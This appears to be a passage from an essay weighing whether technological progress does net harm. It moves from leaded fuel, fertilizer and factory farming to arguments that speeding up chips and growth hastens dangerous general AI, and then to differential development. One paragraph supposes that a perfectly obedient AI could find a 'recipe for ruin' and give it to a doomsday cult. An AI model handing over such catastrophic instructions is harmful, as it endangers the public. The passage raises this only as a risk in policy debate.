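Leaded gasoline is the essay's opening case. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, found that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. Lead damages children's brains, yet the last country to ban the fuel for cars did so in 2021. The essay cites an estimate that lead caused 5.5 million deaths from heart disease in 2019. That estimate is at the high end. The Global Burden of Disease study put deaths from lead that year at about 900,000. Both figures also include lead from other sources,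 such as paint and battery recycling. Even the lower figure is a terrible loss of life for the sake of smoother engines, and measures of economic output in the 1950s would not have shown the harm.

Life expectancy already reflects deaths, however, so it is odd to say that the progress story leaves them out. According to the essay, pollution causes 9 million deaths a year, or 16 percent of all deaths. If each of those people would otherwise have lived another 20 years, pollution shortens the average life by 3.2 years. Even with that loss, life expectancy is 73 years, more than 40 years higher than in 1800. To cancel that gain, hidden harms would have to be mainly illness and unhappiness among living people, suffering among animals, or damage that arrives later.

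World Health Organization figures suggest that people spend most of their added years in good health, contrary to the essay's claim that there is little evidence of this. Between 2000 and 2019, life expectancy rose by about six years and healthy life expectancy by more than five. The essay is right that much of the long-run gain came from saving infants, but that is hardly a reason to discount it, and adults gained too. A five-year-old in England in 1841 could expect to live to about 55, while one today can expect to reach about 82.

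The essay says that poverty, measured at $6.85 a day, has barely fallen in 30 years. This is true of the number of people below that line, which has stayed at around 3.5 billion. But world population grew from 5.3 billion to about 8 billion over that time, so the share below the line fell from about two-thirds to 44 percent. The share is the right measure of whether a typical person is better off, though the number may matter more to someone who thinks each poor life is a separate misfortune.

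Unhappiness is harder to check. The essay cites loneliness, teenage anxiety and rising suicide rates among young people, and researchers disagree about whether average happiness has risen with income in recent decades. The dispute also affects Fish's calculation, because if people had stayed at 0.4 instead of rising to 0.6, four chickens would outweigh one person by 0.26 instead of 0.06.

### The case of artificial fertilizer

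The essay examines in detail the process for making ammonia from nitrogen in the air, which the German chemists Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch developed in the early twentieth century. The process gave farmers nearly unlimited fertilizer. According to the essay, almost two-fifths of the people now alive, about 3.2 billion, would not exist without it.

The essay then lists more than 30 harms. Fertilizer washes into rivers and feeds algae, which use up the oxygen that fish need. Nitrates get into drinking water. Making and using nitrogen fertilizer produces about 2 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. The list also includes pesticides, worse nutrition, crowded cities and the clearing of the Amazon for cattle, which the essay counts on the grounds that a smaller population would want less beef.

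The first few items are well established and serious, but the last ones show a problem with the method. If damage to the Amazon counts against fertilizer because fertilizer allowed more people to live, those people's lives must count in its favor. At Fish's value of 0.6 units per life each year, 3.2 billion lives are worth 1.9 billion units a year, and the essay never compares its list with a benefit of that kind. However, counting such indirect effects also helps Fish's case. Farmers use almost a quarter of the world's cropland solely to grow animal feed, so fertilizer, which ended most famines, helped make today's poultry farms possible.

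As a remedy, the essay recommends regenerative agriculture, which restores soil with compost, cover crops and grazing, and replaces synthetic fertilizer. When Sri Lanka abruptly banned imports of synthetic fertilizer in April 2021, rice production fell by about a fifth within six months, and the government lifted the ban before the end of the year. A slower change might go better. But much of the damage from fertilizer comes from waste, since crops absorb only about half the nitrogen that farmers apply, and farmers could reduce this waste without giving up fertilizer.

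The essay's larger claim that harm is the norm for new technology has a weakness. The essay accuses defenders of progress of cherry-picking, but asbestos and thalidomide are selective examples too, famous because they did so much harm. To learn what is normal, someone would have to take a random sample of inventions and add up the good and bad effects of each. The essay itself grants that few people would give up anesthesia or bring back smallpox, and that any successful future will probably need advanced technology.

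The French sociologist Jacques Ellul made a similar argument in the 1950s and 1960s. He wrote about "technique", meaning every method that people adopt because it is the most efficient, from assembly lines to advertising. Ellul held that technical progress always involves some loss, that its good and bad effects are inseparable, and that it creates more problems than it solves. He was also more pessimistic than the Consilience Project about people's ability to direct it, because he thought that anyone who declines the most efficient method loses to someone who adopts it.

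### What the record predicts

Ellul's claim that good and bad effects are inseparable is too strong for either leaded fuel or chicken farming. Engines didn't need lead, since chemists already knew that alcohol also prevented knocking, and public health scientists warned about leaded fuel in the 1920s. Poultry farmers could use breeds that grow more slowly and suffer less. *New study reveals preventing an hour of intense pain in chickens costs...* (2025), a press release about research in *Nature Food*, reports that at European carbon prices, the extra emissions from such reforms cost less than a hundredth of a cent for each hour of intense pain prevented.

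That moves some of the blame from the technology to the people using it, but the harm still belongs in the total. If people almost everywhere use cheap feed and antibiotics to crowd animals into sheds, then anyone who develops such tools should expect it, and the harm is a side effect of the tools even though it depends on people's choices.

Later technology has repaired some damage. Midgley also developed the refrigerants that thinned the ozone layer, but chemists found substitutes, governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the originals, and the layer is now recovering. Lead levels in American children's blood have fallen by more than 90 percent since the late 1970s. But nobody can restore the abilities that adults lost to lead as children, and some pollution is too widespread to clean up. The Consilience Project cites an estimate that removing one small group of "forever chemicals" from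 the environment would cost about 7,000 times the world's annual output. Meat grown from cells could prevent most of the future suffering of farmed animals, if it ever becomes good enough and cheap enough to replace meat from animals.

A bad record predicts a bad future only if its cause persists. Treating animals well usually costs money, so a producer who is indifferent to them will tend to treat them badly whenever that is cheaper. This counts against one reply to Fish, which is that factory farming is a single unlucky case. The reasoning behind that reply is that people harm farm animals out of indifference, not malice, and that indifference could just as easily turn out well for whoever is affected next.

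The harms that were repaired also affected people who could respond to them. Parents worried about lead and sunbathers worried about the ozone layer could object, vote, sue or buy something else. Chickens and people not yet born can do none of this. The record therefore gives some reason to expect that people will eventually correct harms to themselves, but much less reason to expect that they will correct harms to anyone who can't complain, which might one day include conscious AIs. There are exceptions, such as the European Union's ban on barren battery cages for hens, which took full effect in 2012 after people complained on the birds' behalf.

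Correction may still come too late if technology spreads faster than it used to. Suppose a harmful product takes 25 years to reach everyone, at a steady rate, and governments ban it after 20. The total harm equals that of 8 years of universal use. If the product reaches everyone in 5 years and the ban still takes 20, the harm equals that of 17.5 years of universal use, more than twice as much. To keep the harm at the old level, governments would have to act within about 10 years instead of 20.

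## Whether AI risk makes high-tech progress as a whole a net harm

No record of past technology can include a harm that hasn't happened yet. A faster computer chip helps doctors read scans, but it also helps AI developers. If general AI is likely to cause a catastrophe, bringing it closer is a side effect that could outweigh everything else the chip does. Some people extend this argument from chips to advanced technology in general:

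1. Advances in chips, software and science bring general AI sooner.
2. The sooner it arrives, the less prepared people are, and the more likely a catastrophe becomes.
3. The expected loss from this extra risk is larger than the direct good that the advances do.
4. So high-tech progress as a whole does more harm than good, even if most inventions are useful.

*How bad would AI progress need to be for us to think* raises a problem for effective altruists, who widely regard AI progress as dangerous and other progress as very good. Economic growth and better science also help AI researchers, so anyone who fears AI progress has to explain why they still welcome other kinds of progress.

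### Where the argument comes from

Yudkowsky (2013) asked in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* whether slower growth would improve humanity's odds of building friendly AI, an older name for aligned AI. He thought it would be nearly right to see economic growth as a huge part of human welfare in a world without dangerous AI. But he thought growth would probably help unaligned AI more than safety research. Safety research needs a long series of insights that build on one another, so adding people speeds it up only a little. Developers who don't care about safety can divide their work among many teams and use computing power to make up for poor understanding.

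Suppose that making AI safe takes 20 years because each insight depends on the one before, while building general AI takes 10,000 researcher-years of work that any number of people can share. With 400 AI researchers, building the AI takes 25 years, so the safety work finishes first. If economic growth pays for 800 researchers, building the AI takes 12.5 years, and it arrives 7.5 years before anyone knows how to make it safe.

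*Economic growth and parallelization of work*, a reply to the post, argues the opposite. If the population stays the same, growth lets each person do more in a lifetime, for example because a driverless car frees the hours they spent in traffic. If everyone in the example works 25 percent faster, safety takes 16 years and the AI takes 20, so safety is still finished first. The answer depends on whether growth mainly adds people and computers to AI or mainly makes each researcher faster. The AI boom has added many people and computers, which fits Yudkowsky's version better, although AI assistants now also save researchers time.

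In the discussion under the post, Paul Christiano gave Yudkowsky's whole chain of assumptions a probability of less than 1 percent. Yudkowsky replied that one can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough steps, and offered different odds:

- at least 5 to 1 that the distant future depends on the goals of a self-improving AI
- at least 2 to 1 that safety work is harder to divide up than other AI work
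- at least 10 to 1 that growth affects the distant future mainly through AI

The ranges Yudkowsky gave multiply to between 50 and 65 percent, which is enough to make slower growth the better bet but hardly enough to be confident.

Yudkowsky asked whether a good person should pass up chances to speed up economic growth. He had several ideas for speeding it up, such as a network of robotic electric cars, but was reluctant to promote anything that would leave everyone worse off if it succeeded. He did not propose deliberately slowing the world economy, since one person's effect would be tiny and many ways of doing it are risky.

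Bostrom made a narrower case in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading guide to part of the book, Bostrom argued that better hardware brings machine intelligence sooner and lets developers build it by brute force, with less understanding of how it works. A large stock of powerful computers would also let a new AI improve itself faster, leaving people less time to react. Cheap hardware also helps small projects, which may care less about safety. Bostrom concluded that faster hardware progress is probably bad on the impersonal view.

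Computers also made the internet possible, which enabled much of the research on AI risk, but Bostrom suspected that hardware was already good enough for these purposes. The guide objects that people in the 1800s could have said the same about their machines. This objection looks stronger now because the AI systems that outperform doctors on difficult diagnoses run on chips that did not exist in 2014.

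### How much extra risk would cancel a year of progress

For illustration only, we can credit high technology with all of one year's ordinary progress outside AI research. At the usual US growth rate of 2 percent a year, the extra output is worth about 0.29 years of present welfare by the earlier dollar method. Life expectancy rose by about 0.3 years annually between 2000 and 2019, which brings the total benefit to about 0.6 years.

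The extra risk of catastrophe that would cancel the benefit is 0.6 divided by V, the value of the future. The last column of the table is calculated on the assumption that each year of lost preparation raises the risk by one percentage point.

| V, in years of present welfare | Extra risk that cancels a year's progress | How much sooner general AI would have to arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 40 (people now alive) | 1.5 points | 18 months |
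| 1,330 (if a risk of 7% a century never ends) | 0.045 points | 16 days |
| 10,000 | 0.006 points | 2 days |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00006 points | Half an hour |

If only living people count, the argument fails on these numbers. A year of ordinary progress can't bring AI forward by 18 months, because even skipping a year entirely would bring it forward by only 12. The argument would work only if a year of preparation were worth much more. At five points a year, for example, the limit would fall from 18 months to less than four.

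Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, goes further and supports speeding up AI itself, arguing that faster medical progress and greater prosperity would benefit billions of people alive today. Barnett rightly notes that people almost never ask about effects over billions of years except in debates about AI, but few other decisions could end human history.

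With V at 10,000 years, the argument is much harder to rebut. If a year's progress in chips, electricity and software brings general AI one month closer, it adds 0.08 percentage points of risk, about 14 times the limit. The expected loss is 8 years of present welfare, against a benefit of 0.6 years. Counting the benefit to later generations for 200 years would raise the limit on how much sooner AI could arrive only from 2 days to 11. An earlier AI might also end other dangers sooner, but at a risk of 7 percent a century, ending them a month earlier would avoid only 0.006 percentage points of risk.

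The one-month and one-point figures are guesses, and the conclusion depends on them. If an extra year of preparation would achieve nothing, progress adds no risk by shortening the time to prepare.

### Steering instead of adding up

A single total for all technology doesn't seem to help with any decision, because nobody chooses between all progress and none. Suppose the 0.6 years of benefit come from 100 inventions. Five of them speed up AI and together add 0.1 percentage points of risk, five protect against disasters and together remove 0.05 points, and the other 90 do neither. With V at 10,000, the total is −4.4 years. Without the five that speed up AI, it would be about +5.6, so the sensible response to the negative total is to hold back only those five.

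This is called differential development. Michael Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) traces the term to a 2002 paper by Bostrom. A later definition, quoted in *Differential technological development*, also includes slowing down the dangerous technologies. Christiano has called differential progress ten times as important as progress in general and guessed that, on average, the social sciences help in this respect while the hard sciences do some harm.

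One difficulty is telling which technologies belong in which group. Bostrom considered brain emulation, the copying of a human brain in software, which might produce a machine with human values. But research on it could first lead to an AI that uses some of the brain's methods without having human values, in which case a project meant to make AI safer might make it more dangerous.

Another objection, from a reader of Christiano's work, is that people have plenty of experience speeding up progress but little experience changing its direction. That is too pessimistic, since governments have phased out ozone-destroying chemicals and limited the spread of nuclear weapons, but in those cases they knew what the danger was. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, in *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, leave open the question of when and how such steering is workable.

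The net effect of high-tech progress as a whole still matters for decisions that affect all of it at once. For example, a voter may have to choose between a party that would double the science budget and one that would cut it, when no candidate would fund only the safe research.

### Inventions with almost no link to AI

Most technologies do very little to advance AI. A malaria drug doesn't make chips faster, and growth in the poorest countries adds almost nothing to AI research. But when V is large, even a slight effect could matter. Suppose a drug saves 100,000 people, each of whom lives another 50 years. Spread over 8 billion people, that is 0.0006 years of present welfare. With V at 10,000 and the same one-point assumption, the drug would be a net harm if it brought general AI forward by more than about three minutes.

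Nobody could detect such an effect or even be sure of its direction. One survivor might become a chip designer, and another a safety researcher or a politician who regulates AI well. The calculation is useful for a technology that plainly speeds up AI, such as a new kind of processor. For the drug, the only effect anyone can estimate is the 100,000 lives saved.

### Whether safety speeds up as well

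General progress also gives safety researchers better tools. But Christiano (2014), in *On progress and prosperity*, argues that progress speeds up the arrival of problems almost as much as the arrival of solutions. If the world of 1800 had suddenly become the world of 1900, the nineteenth century would have been much more pleasant, but everything afterward would have happened the same way, 100 years earlier. Exponential growth also has to stop eventually, so people in the distant future will reach about the same level of technology however quickly we go now.

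Christiano was arguing against the view that progress is very valuable for the distant future, but the same reasoning counts against the view that it is very harmful. If a general speedup hardly changes the distant future and greatly benefits people over the next century, it is good on balance.

But that requires safety research to keep pace almost exactly. Suppose a year's progress brings general AI four weeks closer and brings safety research forward by three weeks. People lose one week of preparation overall, which adds about 0.02 points of risk. With V at 10,000, that added risk is still three times the break-even level.

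Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, gives a reason to expect safety to fall behind. Markets provide safety well when customers can see the danger. After three de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jet airliners, crashed within a year, the plane's sales never recovered and other manufacturers learned to build safer planes. Markets do much worse when the harm is slow or falls on everyone. Early refrigerators used ammonia, which killed people when it leaked, so manufacturers switched to chemicals that were safe in the kitchen but damaged the ozone layer. An AI company likewise has good commercial reasons to stop its chatbot from insulting customers, but weaker ones to reduce a risk that the whole world bears.

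Safety and progress can also help each other. In *Why We Fund Both Progress and Safety*, Berger and Oehlsen explain why their grantmaking organization, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), supports both. Cheap DNA sequencing, for example, now lets scientists look for unfamiliar viruses in wastewater. Neglecting safety can also hold progress back, as when the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power plant turned much of the American public against nuclear energy. Even so, Berger and Oehlsen think companies and governments invest too little in AI safety, and their organization spends most of its AI budget on reducing the dangers.

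### The dangers of standing still

*Safe stasis fallacy* criticizes the assumption that stagnation is safer than progress. The anti-nuclear movement did not campaign for coal, but demand for electricity kept growing, so delaying nuclear plants meant burning more coal. A halt to new technology would likewise leave people with the dangerous technology they already have.

How much this matters depends on how long the halt lasts. If the danger from everything except AI is 7 percent a century, a one-year halt adds 0.07 points of risk, far less than the one point that a year of preparation removes in the example. A slowdown is therefore worthwhile as long as the preparation keeps going well, but a permanent halt is not, because, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner argued, the existing dangers keep adding up.

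The danger of waiting could be larger than 7 percent a century. *Superintelligence 27* reports an argument by Kenzi Amodei that we should worry more about dangers other than AI. We can detect about 10²² stars but have seen no sign of another civilization, so something must stop nearly all of those stars from producing a civilization that spreads widely. An AI that had destroyed its makers would probably spread too, and we would notice it. So if most civilizations perish, something other than AI probably kills them. But we may well have passed the obstacle already, because life itself may hardly ever begin, so the argument is a weak reason to hurry.

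Prosperity may also make people more careful. Readers of Yudkowsky's post argued that slow growth makes societies more bitter, radicalizes the poor and tempts governments to bet on risky technology to restore growth. One pointed out that a cold war between the United States and China would slow the economy while speeding up research with military uses.

Effects like these could easily outweigh the time gained. Suppose growth is halved for a decade, so that the world loses five years of progress and general AI arrives five months later. Under the earlier assumptions, that delay removes about 0.4 percentage points of risk. But if the hardship also raises the chance of an AI arms race from 30 to 40 percent, and such a race raises the risk from 10 to 20 percent, that adds 1 percentage point, so the slowdown would increase risk overall.

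Christiano replies that people should distinguish being rich from getting rich quickly. Wealth may well support good courts, schools and treaties, but it is much less clear that these depend on how fast wealth is rising. Japan has grown slowly since the early 1990s and remains peaceful and well governed. Poor countries are different because they don't yet have the wealth. Growth there would bring the greatest benefit and contribute the least to AI development, so the net-harm argument applies least to it.

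### If general AI is coming anyway

The timing of general AI matters even if Bostrom's conjecture is right and people will eventually develop every useful technology they can. The net-harm argument is about that timing, so restraint is not necessarily futile. The order of inventions matters too. For example, a defense against missiles is more useful if it comes before many countries have missiles than after.

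A better version of the objection is that no single country controls the pace of progress. Suppose a country that does a quarter of the world's research stops for a year, and other countries make up half of the lost research. World progress falls by only an eighth, which delays general AI by about four days instead of a month.

Yet the benefits the world gives up also fall to an eighth. With V at 10,000, the delay gains about one year of present welfare and loses less than a tenth of a year, so the gain still exceeds the loss. The practical problem is that the country would probably bear most of the loss, while the extra safety would go to everyone. The delay could even be harmful if less careful people took over the work.

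### Wise optimism

Nielsen worked mainly on AI from 2011 to 2015 and later began to doubt whether to work on science and technology at all. The doubt extends beyond AI because Nielsen, like von Neumann, thinks that useful and dangerous knowledge come together. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but also to nuclear weapons, and physicists in the 1920s could not have chosen to discover only the useful parts.

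Nielsen worries most about a "recipe for ruin", a simple set of instructions, cheap to carry out, with which a small group of ordinary people could do catastrophic damage. An example would be an easy way to make a deadly pandemic virus. Like Tabarrok, Nielsen points out that the danger depends partly on what defenses exist, but there might be no defense against some recipes.

If Nielsen is right, aligning AI would not be enough to prevent catastrophe. An AI that obeyed its users perfectly could find a recipe for ruin and give it to a doomsday cult. Alignment research could even make this happen sooner, because a more reliable AI is a better product and attracts more investment.

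Nielsen nevertheless rejects despair. Several disasters that Nielsen's teachers predicted, including the loss of the ozone layer, did not happen because people took the threats seriously and acted. Nielsen uses "coceleration" to mean developing safety and new capabilities together, so that safety is always sufficient for the power people have. This is close to differential development, but it puts less weight on choosing harmless branches of science and more on building protection as knowledge grows.

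DNA synthesis gives an idea of what that involves. Companies that make about 80 percent of the world's synthetic DNA belong to a consortium whose members check customers and compare orders with a database of dangerous pathogens. But the checks are easy to evade, and a list of the worst pathogens could help an attacker. Nielsen also considers a tax on dangerous AI, but the rate would be very hard to set. Three successive US administrations estimated the damage from a ton of carbon emissions at about $50, less than $10 and more than $200, and carbon is far easier to measure than the hidden dangers of an AI system.

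The argument's main weakness is its claim that recipes for ruin probably exist. Nielsen admits that this claim rests largely on intuition, and suggests that physicists and chemists find it more plausible than economists do because they have a better feel for what matter can do. That may be so, but an intuition that varies so much by profession is a weak reason to slow down science. It is a better reason to take precautions such as stricter screening of DNA orders, which would be worth having even if such a recipe were unlikely to exist.

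### What follows for one person's work

Even if high-tech progress were a net harm, not every engineer's work would be harmful. In the example of 100 inventions, 95 do no harm, and the other five make the total negative. Engineers know more about their work than that it is high-tech, so they don't have to judge it by the average. An engineer who designs vaccine refrigerators can be fairly sure that the work isn't among the five.

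In the same way, a positive total would not justify every contribution. Berger and Oehlsen cite an estimate that each dollar of research and development returns about $14 to society. That average includes both penicillin and leaded gasoline, but the benefits of penicillin don't justify putting lead in fuel. The average is a reason to fund research in general, but a particular project has to be judged by its own results.

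Some people try to offset the harm instead. Berger and Oehlsen fund work on making science more productive, which could also hasten engineered pandemics. They therefore devote about 20 percent of that budget to projects that should improve biological safety, and they believe this makes the budget as a whole good for safety. Offsetting is reasonable for a funder whose harm and remedy concern the same danger, but it would be a poor excuse for someone who could easily have avoided the harm. It also relies on an estimate of the harm that could be too low, and their own biosecurity team thinks the forecasts Clancy used badly underestimate the danger.

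A person's impact also depends on who would do the work otherwise. If an equally good engineer would take the job, accepting or refusing it changes little. The usual defense that "someone else would do it" therefore reduces the good a person can take credit for as much as the harm they are responsible for. This defense is weakest for unusually talented people, who are the hardest to replace.

Nielsen considered taking a book about neural networks offline but decided that the gesture would be shortsighted. The essay advises against working for companies trying to build general AI unless they make major sacrifices for the kinds of safety that markets don't reward. In December 2024, Nielsen was not confident that any leading company was making such sacrifices.

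The hardest cases to judge are people who make general tools, such as faster chips or better programming languages. Hospitals and AI developers both use these tools, so the same improvement can have a large direct benefit and a real effect on when general AI arrives. A chip designer who takes the danger seriously could, without quitting, work on processors for medical devices instead of data centers, for example, or on features that would let inspectors verify how much computing power an AI company uses.
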